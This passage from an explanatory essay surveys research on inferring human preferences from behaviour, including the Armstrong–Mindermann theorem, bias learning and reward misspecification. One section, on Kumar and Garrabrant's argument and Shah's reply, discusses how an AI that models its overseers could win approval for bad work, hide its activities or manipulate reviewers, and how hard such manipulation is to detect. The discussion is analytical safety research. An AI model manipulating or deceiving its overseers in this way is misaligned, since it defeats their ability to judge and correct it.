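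$$I = \log_2 \sum_{\text{goals}} (\text{chance of attaining the goal})^2$$

Someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power, while someone with a 50% chance at each of eight goals has 1 bit, because squaring the chances favours reliable options. This example ignores delay, which also reduces the chances.

The objective then combines people in a way that favours the least powerful. With its inequality parameter $\xi$ set to 1, the total for a group is

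$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{\text{people}} 2^{-I}$$

Two people with 2 bits of power each give a total of 1, while one person with 3 bits and another with 1 give about 0.68. Increasing the more powerful person's power further would add very little. This measure handles the manager's meeting rooms better than maximising one user's empowerment does, although Heitzig and Potham have so far offered only theory and stylised examples.

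Heitzig and Potham's objective requires a model of how people would act if they had each possible goal, although the system doesn't need to know which goals they actually have. IRL uses such a model, the planner from earlier sections, to infer a reward from behaviour, whereas this system uses it to predict which of many possible goals people could reach. Heitzig and Potham allow the planner to include bounded rationality, and it probably should. If it assumed perfect rationality, the system could give someone a control panel with a thousand settings and count every result as within their power, even if they could never find the right switch.

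### The argument for keeping human models out

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant go further and argue that it may be safer for an advanced system to know little about people. They imagine asking an advanced system to design a city's transport network. People test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. If the system has no model of people, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good. If it does have one, it may have found designs that win approval whether or not they are good.

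A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose one design in ten is good, and reviewers approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. An approved design then has a 50% chance of being good. Now suppose the system learns enough about the reviewers to get approval for 80% of its bad designs. The reviewers approve far more designs, but an approved design has only an 11% chance of being good.

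Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a weaker version of this problem remains without human models. Developers who keep rejecting designs that look bad and adjusting the system may eventually accept a design that happens to fool them. But developers get only a limited number of attempts, whereas a system that models its reviewers can search for ways to please them every time it runs.

Their other main worry is manipulation. A good model of human psychology would help a system predict what its overseers will overlook, hide its activities or talk them into something. Bugs would be more dangerous too. If a programming error reversed the sign of the objective, a system built to solve puzzles would solve them badly, whereas one built to satisfy human preferences might try to frustrate them.

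This argument applies to training data as well as to objectives. Rewarding a language model only for correct proofs would keep human choice out of the reward, but the model would still have learned a great deal about people from its training text. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in computer-generated virtual worlds instead, which would mean giving up such text, the main source of general knowledge in today's models.

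They also acknowledge difficulties. A useful task is hard to specify completely without drawing on what people want, and a transport network is for people in any case. Even puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. They conclude that designers should decide early whether to use human models, because a project that uses them needs to use them very well.

### Shah's reply

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a conversation in which Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disagrees with Garrabrant. Shah's main objection is that avoiding human models would also rule out a valuable kind of oversight. If people judge only a system's results, the system can learn from their feedback without learning much about them. But a system can reach good results by bad reasoning, so it may be safer for people to judge its reasoning too. A system that has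 to satisfy those judgements will learn something about the people making them.

Shah also thinks that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task. As a rough guess, feedback on reasoning might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold. It would make almost no difference in a sales or marketing system, since the task already requires detailed knowledge of people. Shah would therefore favour steering AI towards physics and engineering, while putting most safety research into oversight.

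Garrabrant is much more pessimistic about oversight. In Garrabrant's view, researchers might be able to tell, after twenty years of effort, whether a very capable system is thinking about physics or about people. But Garrabrant sees no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about its overseers is honestly trying to satisfy them or trying to manipulate them. If this is right, a system with no reason to think about people would be much easier to monitor, because any sign that it was thinking about them would be a warning.

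That kind of monitoring could suit a system that works only on physics or proofs, but a general assistant has to reason about people to do its job, so its developers have to rely on the oversight that Shah defends.

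## Can behaviour show which choices are mistakes?

A general assistant needs some model of the people it helps, and the obvious way to get one is to watch what they do. But a record of people's choices doesn't show which ones were mistakes. Even with unlimited data and computing power, a machine apparently could not identify the mistakes unless someone supplied an assumption about what people want or how they go wrong. Researchers disagree more about how much to assume than about whether an assumption is needed.

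### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, first author of the video-clip study, posed a version of the problem without any practical obstacles. It assumes unlimited computing power and a lookup table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable description of roughly what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and thinks it remains wide open. It is hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy world.

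To predict what the smart pantry's owner does with a large bag of Doritos, the machine only has to look it up in the table. But the table does not list which snacks the owner regrets. A machine that only has to do as well as the person can copy the table. To do better than the person, it needs an error model, which specifies which parts of the person's behaviour to drop and which to keep. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" and not an afterthought.

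Comparing how well models predict, which is how engineers usually choose between them, does not work here. Suppose one model of the pantry's owner treats eating Doritos as a weakness and buying small bags as a defence against it. A second treats the Doritos as what the owner wants and the small bags as a habit left over from poorer days. With enough adjustment, both can match every entry in the table, but the first implies that the machine should stop ordering Doritos and the second that it should order large bags.

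The problem may hardly matter in narrow tasks. People drive from one place to another fairly rationally, so a simple error model is good enough. Christiano doubts that such a model will be good enough for designing a city or running a company. Progress in cognitive science might not help. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone is looking for. Scientists may instead conclude that the question was never well defined.

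### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which together produce the person's policy $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The machine knows the policy $\pi$ completely and has to work out the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. The paper's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because a planner can produce $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

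Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations, which they call degenerate, that anyone could construct mechanically for any policy, such as always picking tea over coffee.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What the machine should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-greedy: takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
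| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three explanations fit every choice the person has made or ever will make. The greedy explanation looks sensible for tea but becomes absurd when it covers a whole life, because it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does. It implies that nobody ever makes a mistake, and that even the driver who slid past the stop line on ice wanted to slide past it.

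IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities, and observing someone in more environments can resolve some of them. Further observation does not help here, because $\pi$ already describes what the person would do in every situation.

Bayes' rule shows where the missing information has to come from. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

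and someone has to supply $P(p)$, the plausibility of each planner, in advance. In the earlier example of the robot and the rug, each observation changed the odds because the owner's two possible rewards predicted different behaviour under one fixed planner. When the planner can vary too, the rival explanations make identical predictions, so the odds between them never change.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post, compares this to a joke theory of gravity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could count against the angels, but believing in them would do a physicist no harm, because the predictions are the same. The choice between theories of preference that make the same predictions does matter, because a machine may go on to maximise one of the rewards. A reader's comment under the post notes that many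 people drink coffee every day and most have never tried heroin. One error model treats drinking the coffee as the mistake, while another treats avoiding heroin as the mistake, on the grounds that people who try it behave as if they want more.

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly a machine could do in this position. The regret of a policy is the best total reward available minus the total it actually earns, measured by the true reward function. Adapting a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any policy $\pi$ the machine follows,

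$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function would make its regret at least half the worst possible. Suppose it has to serve one of two drinks, each worth between −1 and 1. The worst regret is 2, from serving a drink worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A machine that always serves the same drink risks a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin would get an average value of 0 in that case, so its average regret would be 1, and no policy has a better worst case. The bound covers every reward function, however bizarre, so it does not predict how badly a real system would do.

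### Why simple explanations don't help

Scientists often face theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that this rule fails for preferences. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The argument has three steps:

1. Any explanation that fits the behaviour also yields the policy, since applying the planner to the reward gives $\pi$. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy.
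2. Each degenerate explanation consists of the policy and a few extra instructions, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does". So all three are close to the simplest possible.
3. A sensible explanation needs more information, because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wanted.

In an experiment on anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant number on a later judgement, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The third step therefore involves a lot of detail, because a sensible explanation has to include how much anchoring affected the price each person would pay for each item.

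A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit in the program that describes it. If the sensible explanation is 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, the odds against it start at about $10^{30}$ to 1. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so the data don't change these odds.

Simplicity also gives little reason to prefer a reward function over its exact opposite. Reversing the sign of every reward, and making the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones, adds only a couple of minus signs to the program and leaves the behaviour unchanged. Someone who is slightly bad at getting what they want can therefore also be described as wanting the opposite and being slightly bad at avoiding it.

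Armstrong and Mindermann consider several other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length does not help, since the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy. Limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy explanation, and limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent one. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would probably admit hybrids, such as a planner that is greedy in half of all situations and indifferent in the rest.

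### How much of this is proof

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any policy, and they also prove a regret bound. A referee for NIPS 2018, where the paper appeared, thought the regret result added little to Everitt's and that the claim about simplicity was the real contribution.

That claim is only partly proved. The first two steps, and the point about reversed rewards, depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations such as flipping a sign add only a few bits. Someone could invent a language in which the program for the sensible explanation is the single character 0 and every other program is very long. Switching languages changes all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

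The third step is a conjecture supported by qualitative evidence. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

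All this suggests that a sensible explanation is complicated, but the conjecture holds only if it is more complicated than the behaviour itself, which is also extremely complicated. The shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour may work by combining their real goals with their real limitations. If so, the sensible explanation would be about as short as any, and the degenerate ones, which have to contain the policy, could be slightly longer. The same referee said an earlier draft needed more rigorous support on this point, but expected the central claim to hold and found the reply convincing.

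Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed reward is still a problem. It might be a few bits longer than the sensible one in a language whose basic search command finds the largest number, and a few bits shorter in a language whose command finds the smallest. The choice of language would be a strange basis for deciding whether people like what they choose. So behaviour alone is certainly not enough to show which choices are mistakes, and behaviour plus simplicity very probably isn't either.

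### Assumptions that people already share

People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. The theorem applies to them as much as to machines, so they must share some assumptions about what people value, or what counts as a mistake, that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They hope that a few would be enough and that data could supply the rest.

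The economists Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), had already found that their own field relied on assumptions that choices alone cannot confirm. Someone who always chooses cake over a painful death might still be happier if death were the only option, because well-being could depend on which options are available. Their choices among those options cannot show whether it does. Economists use common sense to rule out this possibility.

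Kőszegi and Rabin then show how much a modest assumption can achieve. An example in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) uses a fair coin that has just come up heads six times. A person can bet on heads, which gives a 55% chance of a dollar if heads comes up, or on tails, which gives a 45% chance of a dollar if tails comes up. They bet on tails. Assume only that they want the dollar and don't care how the coin lands. If they think the chance of tails is $t$, the bet makes sense only when

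$$0.45\,t > 0.55\,(1 - t)$$

which means that $t$ is above 55%. The coin is fair, so they have made a mistake. It is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of heads, tails is "due".

An observer who knows about the mistake can use it to infer a preference. After six heads, the same person asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, they ask for the reverse. Each time, they ask for blueberries on the result they wrongly think is more likely, so they presumably like blueberries more. An observer who assumed their beliefs were correct would learn nothing about which fruit they prefer, because each fruit had the same chance in both arrangements.

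This works well for errors about facts, such as the odds of a coin toss, because the person's belief can be compared with the true probability. Mistakes involving temptation are harder to identify. Suppose someone would be happier with no sweets in the house but never gets rid of them. They may wrongly expect to resist, or they may know they will give in but hate to admit that they need the restriction. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that simple choices cannot distinguish these two explanations.

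*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem that economists and machine learning researchers share. Behaviour does not separately determine what people value, what they believe and how much they discount the future, so researchers have to assume something that the data can't provide. They can assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities and infer their rewards, or they can treat the reward as known, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, and infer the beliefs.

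Knowing what kind of mistake people make may not be enough to work out what is best for them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when people discount hyperbolically, IRL generally cannot learn enough about their rewards to find the policy that is best for them. The earlier doughnut example had an exact solution because it took the person's impatience and randomness as given and left only two values unknown.

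How many assumptions a machine would need is partly an empirical question. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic case, developers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people often overlook options they have never seen". The machine learns from these roughly what a preference is, and can then use psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels as information about preferences. Without any labels, the machine would have no basis for treating a psychology paper as more than another example of human behaviour.

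In the pessimistic case, a few labelled examples are not enough to separate preferences from biases. Armstrong thinks that anchoring has nearly the same form as a taste, because in both some feature of the situation changes how much a person will pay. Racial bias and hindsight bias look different from anchoring and from each other. A machine might therefore classify the labelled examples correctly but make large errors everywhere else, and greater intelligence would not help.

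Language models make the optimistic case somewhat stronger than it was in 2020. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that these models seem to learn from human text how evaluative words relate to each other, and often use them in the right contexts. A model trained on millions of complaints about procrastination can identify fairly well what people call a mistake. But it could use the word correctly and still misclassify a kind of mistake that people rarely write about.

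### Does resource rationality solve the problem?

The three explanations of the tea drinker are a quick test of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' suggestion that resource rationality may avoid the problem. An anti-greedy planner uses its resources badly because it works towards the worst result, so the theory would give it almost no probability. The theory would also rule out the indifferent planner, which ignores rewards.

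But resource rationality does not rule out the greedy explanation, in which a person wants exactly what they do and so is perfectly rational, with no need to allow for limited resources. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. The buyer might like apples more, or might want precisely that sequence of purchases. The suggested remedy is to treat preferences as less plausible when they are hard to compute, but it is easy to check whether someone has bought ten apples and then two oranges. Resource rationality therefore needs a further assumption about which goals people are likely to have.

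The theory also rejects the anti-greedy explanation only because of a starting assumption. If a designer starts out considering that explanation a million times less likely than a sensible rival that predicts the same behaviour, a lifetime of observations will not change those odds. Resource rationality is therefore a normative assumption, which identifies people's preferences with how they would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, who had asked for assumptions of this kind.

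Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of the idea, in which biases might be the best use of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. They thought this would be extremely difficult to work out in practice, and objected that it equates people's goals with what evolution selected for.

Some of the theory is testable, however. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) work out which patterns of apparent mistakes could come from someone who gathers information only as far as it is worth the effort. Any other pattern counts against the theory, which partly answers the worry that almost any choice can be explained as saving effort. But a pattern that fits the theory shows only that inattention could explain the apparent mistakes.

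### Learning the biases from data

Perhaps a machine could learn people's biases instead of having a designer choose them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A system that wrongly attributes this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

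Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner. It takes a map and a set of rewards and gives the probability of each move. Training can adjust the network, the rewards or both until the predicted moves match the observed ones. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they assumed from the start that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That assumption still allows the explanation with every reward reversed, so each of their two algorithms makes a further assumption.

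- The first assumes that the machine knows the person's rewards in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks, then holds it fixed and infers the rewards in the others.
- The second assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then infers the rewards, and finally adjusts the planner and rewards together.

The experiment used simulated people who moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, with or without added random errors. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the first algorithm also received the true rewards for 7,000 of them. The researchers then measured how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the rewards each method inferred.

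On average, the first algorithm earned 89.5% of the maximum and the second earned 86.4%. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, since the same kind of network earned 79.7% when it assumed noisy rationality and 67.0% when it assumed perfect choice.

Neural networks plan only approximately, though. When the simulated person was perfect, an exact planner earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the first algorithm. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss of precision dwarfs the benefit of learning the biases. This is fair for people who make no random errors, but the learned planners were much less fragile. The exact planner earned only 8.7% with two of the six kinds of people who made random errors, and its average over everyone was 71.9%.

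In their appendix, the researchers also checked how often each method predicted the perfect simulated person's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| First algorithm (some rewards known) | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Second algorithm (person close to optimal) | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Second algorithm without its near-optimal start | 2.6% | 72.4% |
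| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The method that predicted best inferred nearly useless rewards, while the best rewards came from the method that predicted worst. The prediction scores are rough because several moves were often equally good. Even so, the results are what we would expect from Christiano's argument. Without an assumption about how good people are at getting what they want, fitting their behaviour more closely did not reveal what they wanted.

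The experiment supports learning biases from data, as long as the data come with a normative assumption. It is weaker evidence about real people, who may have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. The first algorithm also needs tasks in which someone already knows what the person wants, which is a reasonable requirement for a video game but much harder to meet for a career or a marriage.

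### People who are still learning

Most of these methods assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same, but people learn from experience. A film viewer may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. Their behaviour over time might show which early choices were mistakes, because the viewer stopped making them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* analyses this situation mathematically, assuming that the machine observes the person's choices but not the reward the person sees from each one.

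The first of the two kinds of learner the paper considers is a no-regret learner, a person whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. The machine can do almost as well as this person by always recommending their last choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's total shortfall after $T$ choices is at most $\sqrt{T}$, the machine's is at most $1 + \sqrt{T}$, which is 11 after 100 choices and 101 after 10,000. The bound per choice falls from 0.11 to about 0.01.

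But the machine can't learn how much this person values the other options. The proof uses someone like the tea drinker, who picks the same option every time. Always choosing tea produces no regret whether tea is worth 1 and coffee 0 or the two are equally good. If the tea ran out, the machine could not infer whether coffee would be a good substitute.

The second kind of learner is noisily rational and has estimates of the rewards that gradually become accurate. This person keeps choosing worse options now and then, and those choices carry information. The machine records the share $p(a)$ of choices that went to each option $a$ and calculates

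$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log p(a) - \text{average of } \log p \text{ over all options}\big) + \text{a constant}$$

This reverses the noisy-rationality formula and extends it to any number of options. The paper proves that the machine's average error shrinks over time if the person keeps choosing every option often enough and the machine knows beta. Guarantees about how closely the machine can match the person's choice probabilities are still conjectures.

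Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to these results, because both models assume that the person ends up choosing what they value, at least most of the time. Someone who gradually learned to avoid everything they liked could leave exactly the same record of choices. The assumption is reasonable for choosing films but doubtful for smoking, because a smoker's behaviour also settles down after some early experiments. The machine would treat the years without smoking as exploration and the addiction as the goal. The models also do not cover biases that never fade, such as raters' fondness for long answers. The paper leaves bounded rationality to later work.

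### What evidence would help

More observations of the same kind cannot settle which explanation is right, but researchers could ask people which of their own choices were mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this with choices between lotteries in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They first asked people whether they wanted certain rules to make their choices for them. One rule was that someone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. People accepted such rules about 85% of the time and deliberately unreasonable versions about 10% of the time.

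The same people then often made choices that broke the rules they had accepted. When the researchers pointed out a conflict, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. So people can identify many of their own mistakes, but in over a third of cases they left the conflict as it was and gave no clear verdict. Using their verdicts also requires assuming, as Nielsen and Rehbeck state, that people's revised judgments reflect what they want more accurately than their first ones.

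Sammy Martin, in a comment on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People tend to approve of more patience than they show, and such differences could point to a bias. The comparison would reduce the number of assumptions a machine needs, but it would miss any bias that affects actions and approval equally.

Another source of evidence is how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that Bob will probably lose, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confident manner that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same call, but an observer who could see which calculation Alice performed could tell them apart. With a real person, the observer would have to interpret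 brain activity, which requires assumptions of its own.

Researchers could test Armstrong's two possibilities more directly by labelling a small set of biases and preferences for a machine, having it sort new cases quite unlike the labelled ones, and comparing its answers with people's considered judgements. Anchoring would be a good case to hold back because it looks a lot like a taste. If the machine still classified it as a bias, a few normative assumptions might be enough; otherwise, developers would have to supply many more by hand.

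## How much harm does a wrong model of the person do?

Developers can give a system more and better assumptions about people, but some will still be wrong. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed human model and how people really choose. If small mismatches cause only small errors in the inferred reward, developers can start with a rough model and improve it. But if small mismatches can cause large errors, even a careful model might give a system the wrong objective.

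### Alice's deadline

Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which takes effort worth 1, or waits. Finishing brings a reward $R$, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. She waits until the last possible day, then does the work. The system has to infer $R$, which measures how much she cares about the task, from her choices.

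A perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, since waiting gains nothing. Under a noisy-rationality model, each day of waiting is therefore evidence that Alice doesn't care. In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, after six days of waiting, the model assigned a very high probability to $R$ being below 1, which would mean that finishing was not worth the effort to her. When she then finished, the only explanation possible under the model was that her choices had been very random all along, and its estimate of $R$ went back to roughly where it had started.

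A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, as with the walker and the doughnut shop, and never became confident that Alice didn't care. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose $R$ is 4, the reward arrives two days after the work, and her impatience $k$ is 1. Working today is worth 4/3 − 1, or 0.33, to her. Working tomorrow is worth 4/4 − 1/2, or 0.5, because she discounts the effort as well as the reward. So she puts it off, and makes the same comparison the next morning. On the ninth day she can no longer put it off, so she works, because 0.33 is better than nothing.

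The mistake would matter most before the deadline. On day six, an assistant using the first model might remove the paper from Alice's calendar, even though finishing it is worth four times the effort to her.

Wrong assumptions about what people know can also mislead a system, as with the driver on the icy road. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone keeps forgetting a password, and the system infers that they mean to keep resetting it.

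A system can also be wrong about which options a person had, an error researchers call choice-set misspecification. Suppose someone prefers salad to soup but always reaches the canteen after the salad has run out. If the system's model lists salad as available, it will infer a preference for soup, with more confidence after each visit. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that such errors can be catastrophic.

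### Good predictions from the wrong motive

A wrong model of a person can be hard to detect because it may still predict their actions well. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a dull task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model based on the assumption that they enjoy dull tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if it gets two days wrong for some minor reason, it scores only 98%. Engineers who choose the more accurate model would then choose the one with the wrong motive.

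Here the wrong explanation can predict behaviour better than the right one. This is a worse problem than the one posed by the theorem that any reward fits any behaviour, where the rival explanations predict equally well. The error would be noticed only if the situation changed. If the person's goal were to pass an exam and the university cancelled it, the first system would expect them to keep studying and might give them more tedious work.

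Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the details of how someone studies would reveal why they study, so the right model should predict better when behaviour is measured more finely. They find this reasonable but not reassuring. In language modelling, researchers had expected programs based on grammatical structure to beat simpler ones that predicted each word from the words just before it, but the simpler programs did better.

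The available data make this problem harder. Internet companies have short records of many people, but their long records cover only what people do online. A long record might show the student reading course notes for months but not the exam or the job that followed. Steinhardt and Evans suggest finding the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right. For the student, those would be predictions about what happens around the exam.

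### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the harm in simulations covering many biases. They started with the Bellman equation, which describes a perfect planner:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[r(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The value $V$ of a situation $s$ is the immediate reward $r$ plus the value of the next situation $s'$, averaged over the possible results of the best action $a$. The probabilities $P$, often called the dynamics, describe how likely each action is to lead to each next situation. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A computer solves the equation by guessing the values and recalculating them until they settle.

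Changing one part of the equation produces a biased planner.

| Part changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | Random errors, as in noisy rationality |
| The probabilities | Optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control |
| The reward | Loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity |
| Adding rewards up | Caring mainly about the most intense moment |
| The discounting | Short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting |

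Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person with one of those reward functions and one of the biases took 3, 15 or 30 actions, and the system used Bayes' rule to update the probability it assigned to each reward function.

They scored the result by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the system gives to the true reward. A system that starts by treating all 64 rewards as equally likely has a loss of $\ln 64$, or 4.16. If the evidence raises the true reward's probability to a half, the loss falls to 0.69. If the evidence lowers it to one in a thousand, the loss rises to 6.9, and the system would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour.

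Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational could be worse than making no inference at all. In one of their examples, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. The system assumes they saw both and infers that the distant reward is not much larger.

Observing a person for longer can make such errors worse. If each action favours a wrong reward over the true one by 1.2 to 1, the odds after 30 actions are about 237 to 1.

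### Why mistakes can be informative

The other, more surprising main finding is that the system often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one when it had an exact model of the bias. Given enough data, this was true for at least one setting of every type of bias except the one based on prospect theory.

A proof in the paper uses a choice between an option worth $\theta$, which is always positive, and an option worth nothing. A perfectly rational person always takes the first, so an observer learns nothing about the size of $\theta$ from their choices. With a beta of 1, a noisily rational person takes it 73% of the time if $\theta$ is 1 and 88% of the time if $\theta$ is 2, so an observer can work out $\theta$ from the percentage.

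Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation, where the system had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the weight, so the system's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 for treating all four weights as equally likely. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the weight was high enough. Observing this driver cut the loss to 0.690, about as good as narrowing four possibilities to two.

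The advantage depends on knowing the bias precisely. Without knowing $\beta$, for example, an observer can't recover $\theta$ from the percentage. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this but also found that a rough model could limit the damage. In many cases, the system did better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength than when it assumed noisy rationality. It also did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

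These results are a strong reason to check the noisy-rationality assumption, but they don't show how often it fails badly with real people. Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function. Researchers who inferred the "true" reward from people's choices or reports would need another human model, which could contain the same error they were testing for.

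### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general relationship between the error in the human model and the error in the reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the person's real choice probabilities $\pi^*$ with the assumed ones $\tilde\pi$:

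$$D = \sum_a \pi^*(a) \log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the assumed model matches the person's behavior. Suppose a person has a beta of 1 and the true reward gap between two options is 1, so they choose the better one 73% of the time. A system that assumes a beta of 0.5 would predict 62% for the same gap, and the divergence is 0.026. From the observed 73%, the system would infer a gap of 2. Hong and colleagues measure the reward error by the squared distance between the inferred and true values, which here is $(2-1)^2$, or 1.

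The first theorem applies when actions vary continuously. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a hypothetical person who is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In one of their examples, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. The person wants low numbers but has a strong quirk in favour of a tiny range next to 1. The range is so narrow that the quirk hardly changes the overall probabilities, but if the one recorded choice falls in that range, the system concludes that the person wants high numbers. This is possible, but the example is contrived because it puts the quirk exactly where the recorded choice is. A real person with this quirk would rarely choose a number in that range.

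The second theorem gives a guarantee under an assumption called strong log-concavity. If $\theta$ is the true reward parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then on average

$$(\tilde\theta - \theta)^2 \leq \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $D$ is averaged over the situations the person encounters. Log-concavity describes how the probability of an action changes with the reward. If we plot the logarithm of that probability against the reward parameter, the curve must have no more than one peak and must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least $c$. Once a rising reward has made an action less likely, a further rise can't make it more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never send them back to vanilla.

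The guarantee holds because the system picks the reward that best predicts the person's choices under the assumed model. Under that model, the true reward predicts the choices worse than the person's actual choice probabilities would, but only by $D$, so the inferred reward can't predict them better than the true reward by more than $D$. If the fit worsens quickly as the reward moves away from the inferred one, the true reward must be close to it.

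In the example with the wrong beta, if reward gaps never exceed 2, then $c$ is about 0.049 and the theorem limits the squared error to 1.07, just above the actual value of 1. If gaps can reach 10, $c$ falls to about 0.0017 and the limit rises to about 32. The limit loosens because a noisily rational person already chooses the better option almost every time when the gap is large, so widening the gap further hardly changes their behaviour. The 99 dull days raise a similar problem, because very different motives lead to nearly the same predictions.

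Log-concavity can also fail completely. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. An observer who sees the person go up can't tell whether the parameter is low or high.

### Tests with simulated and real players

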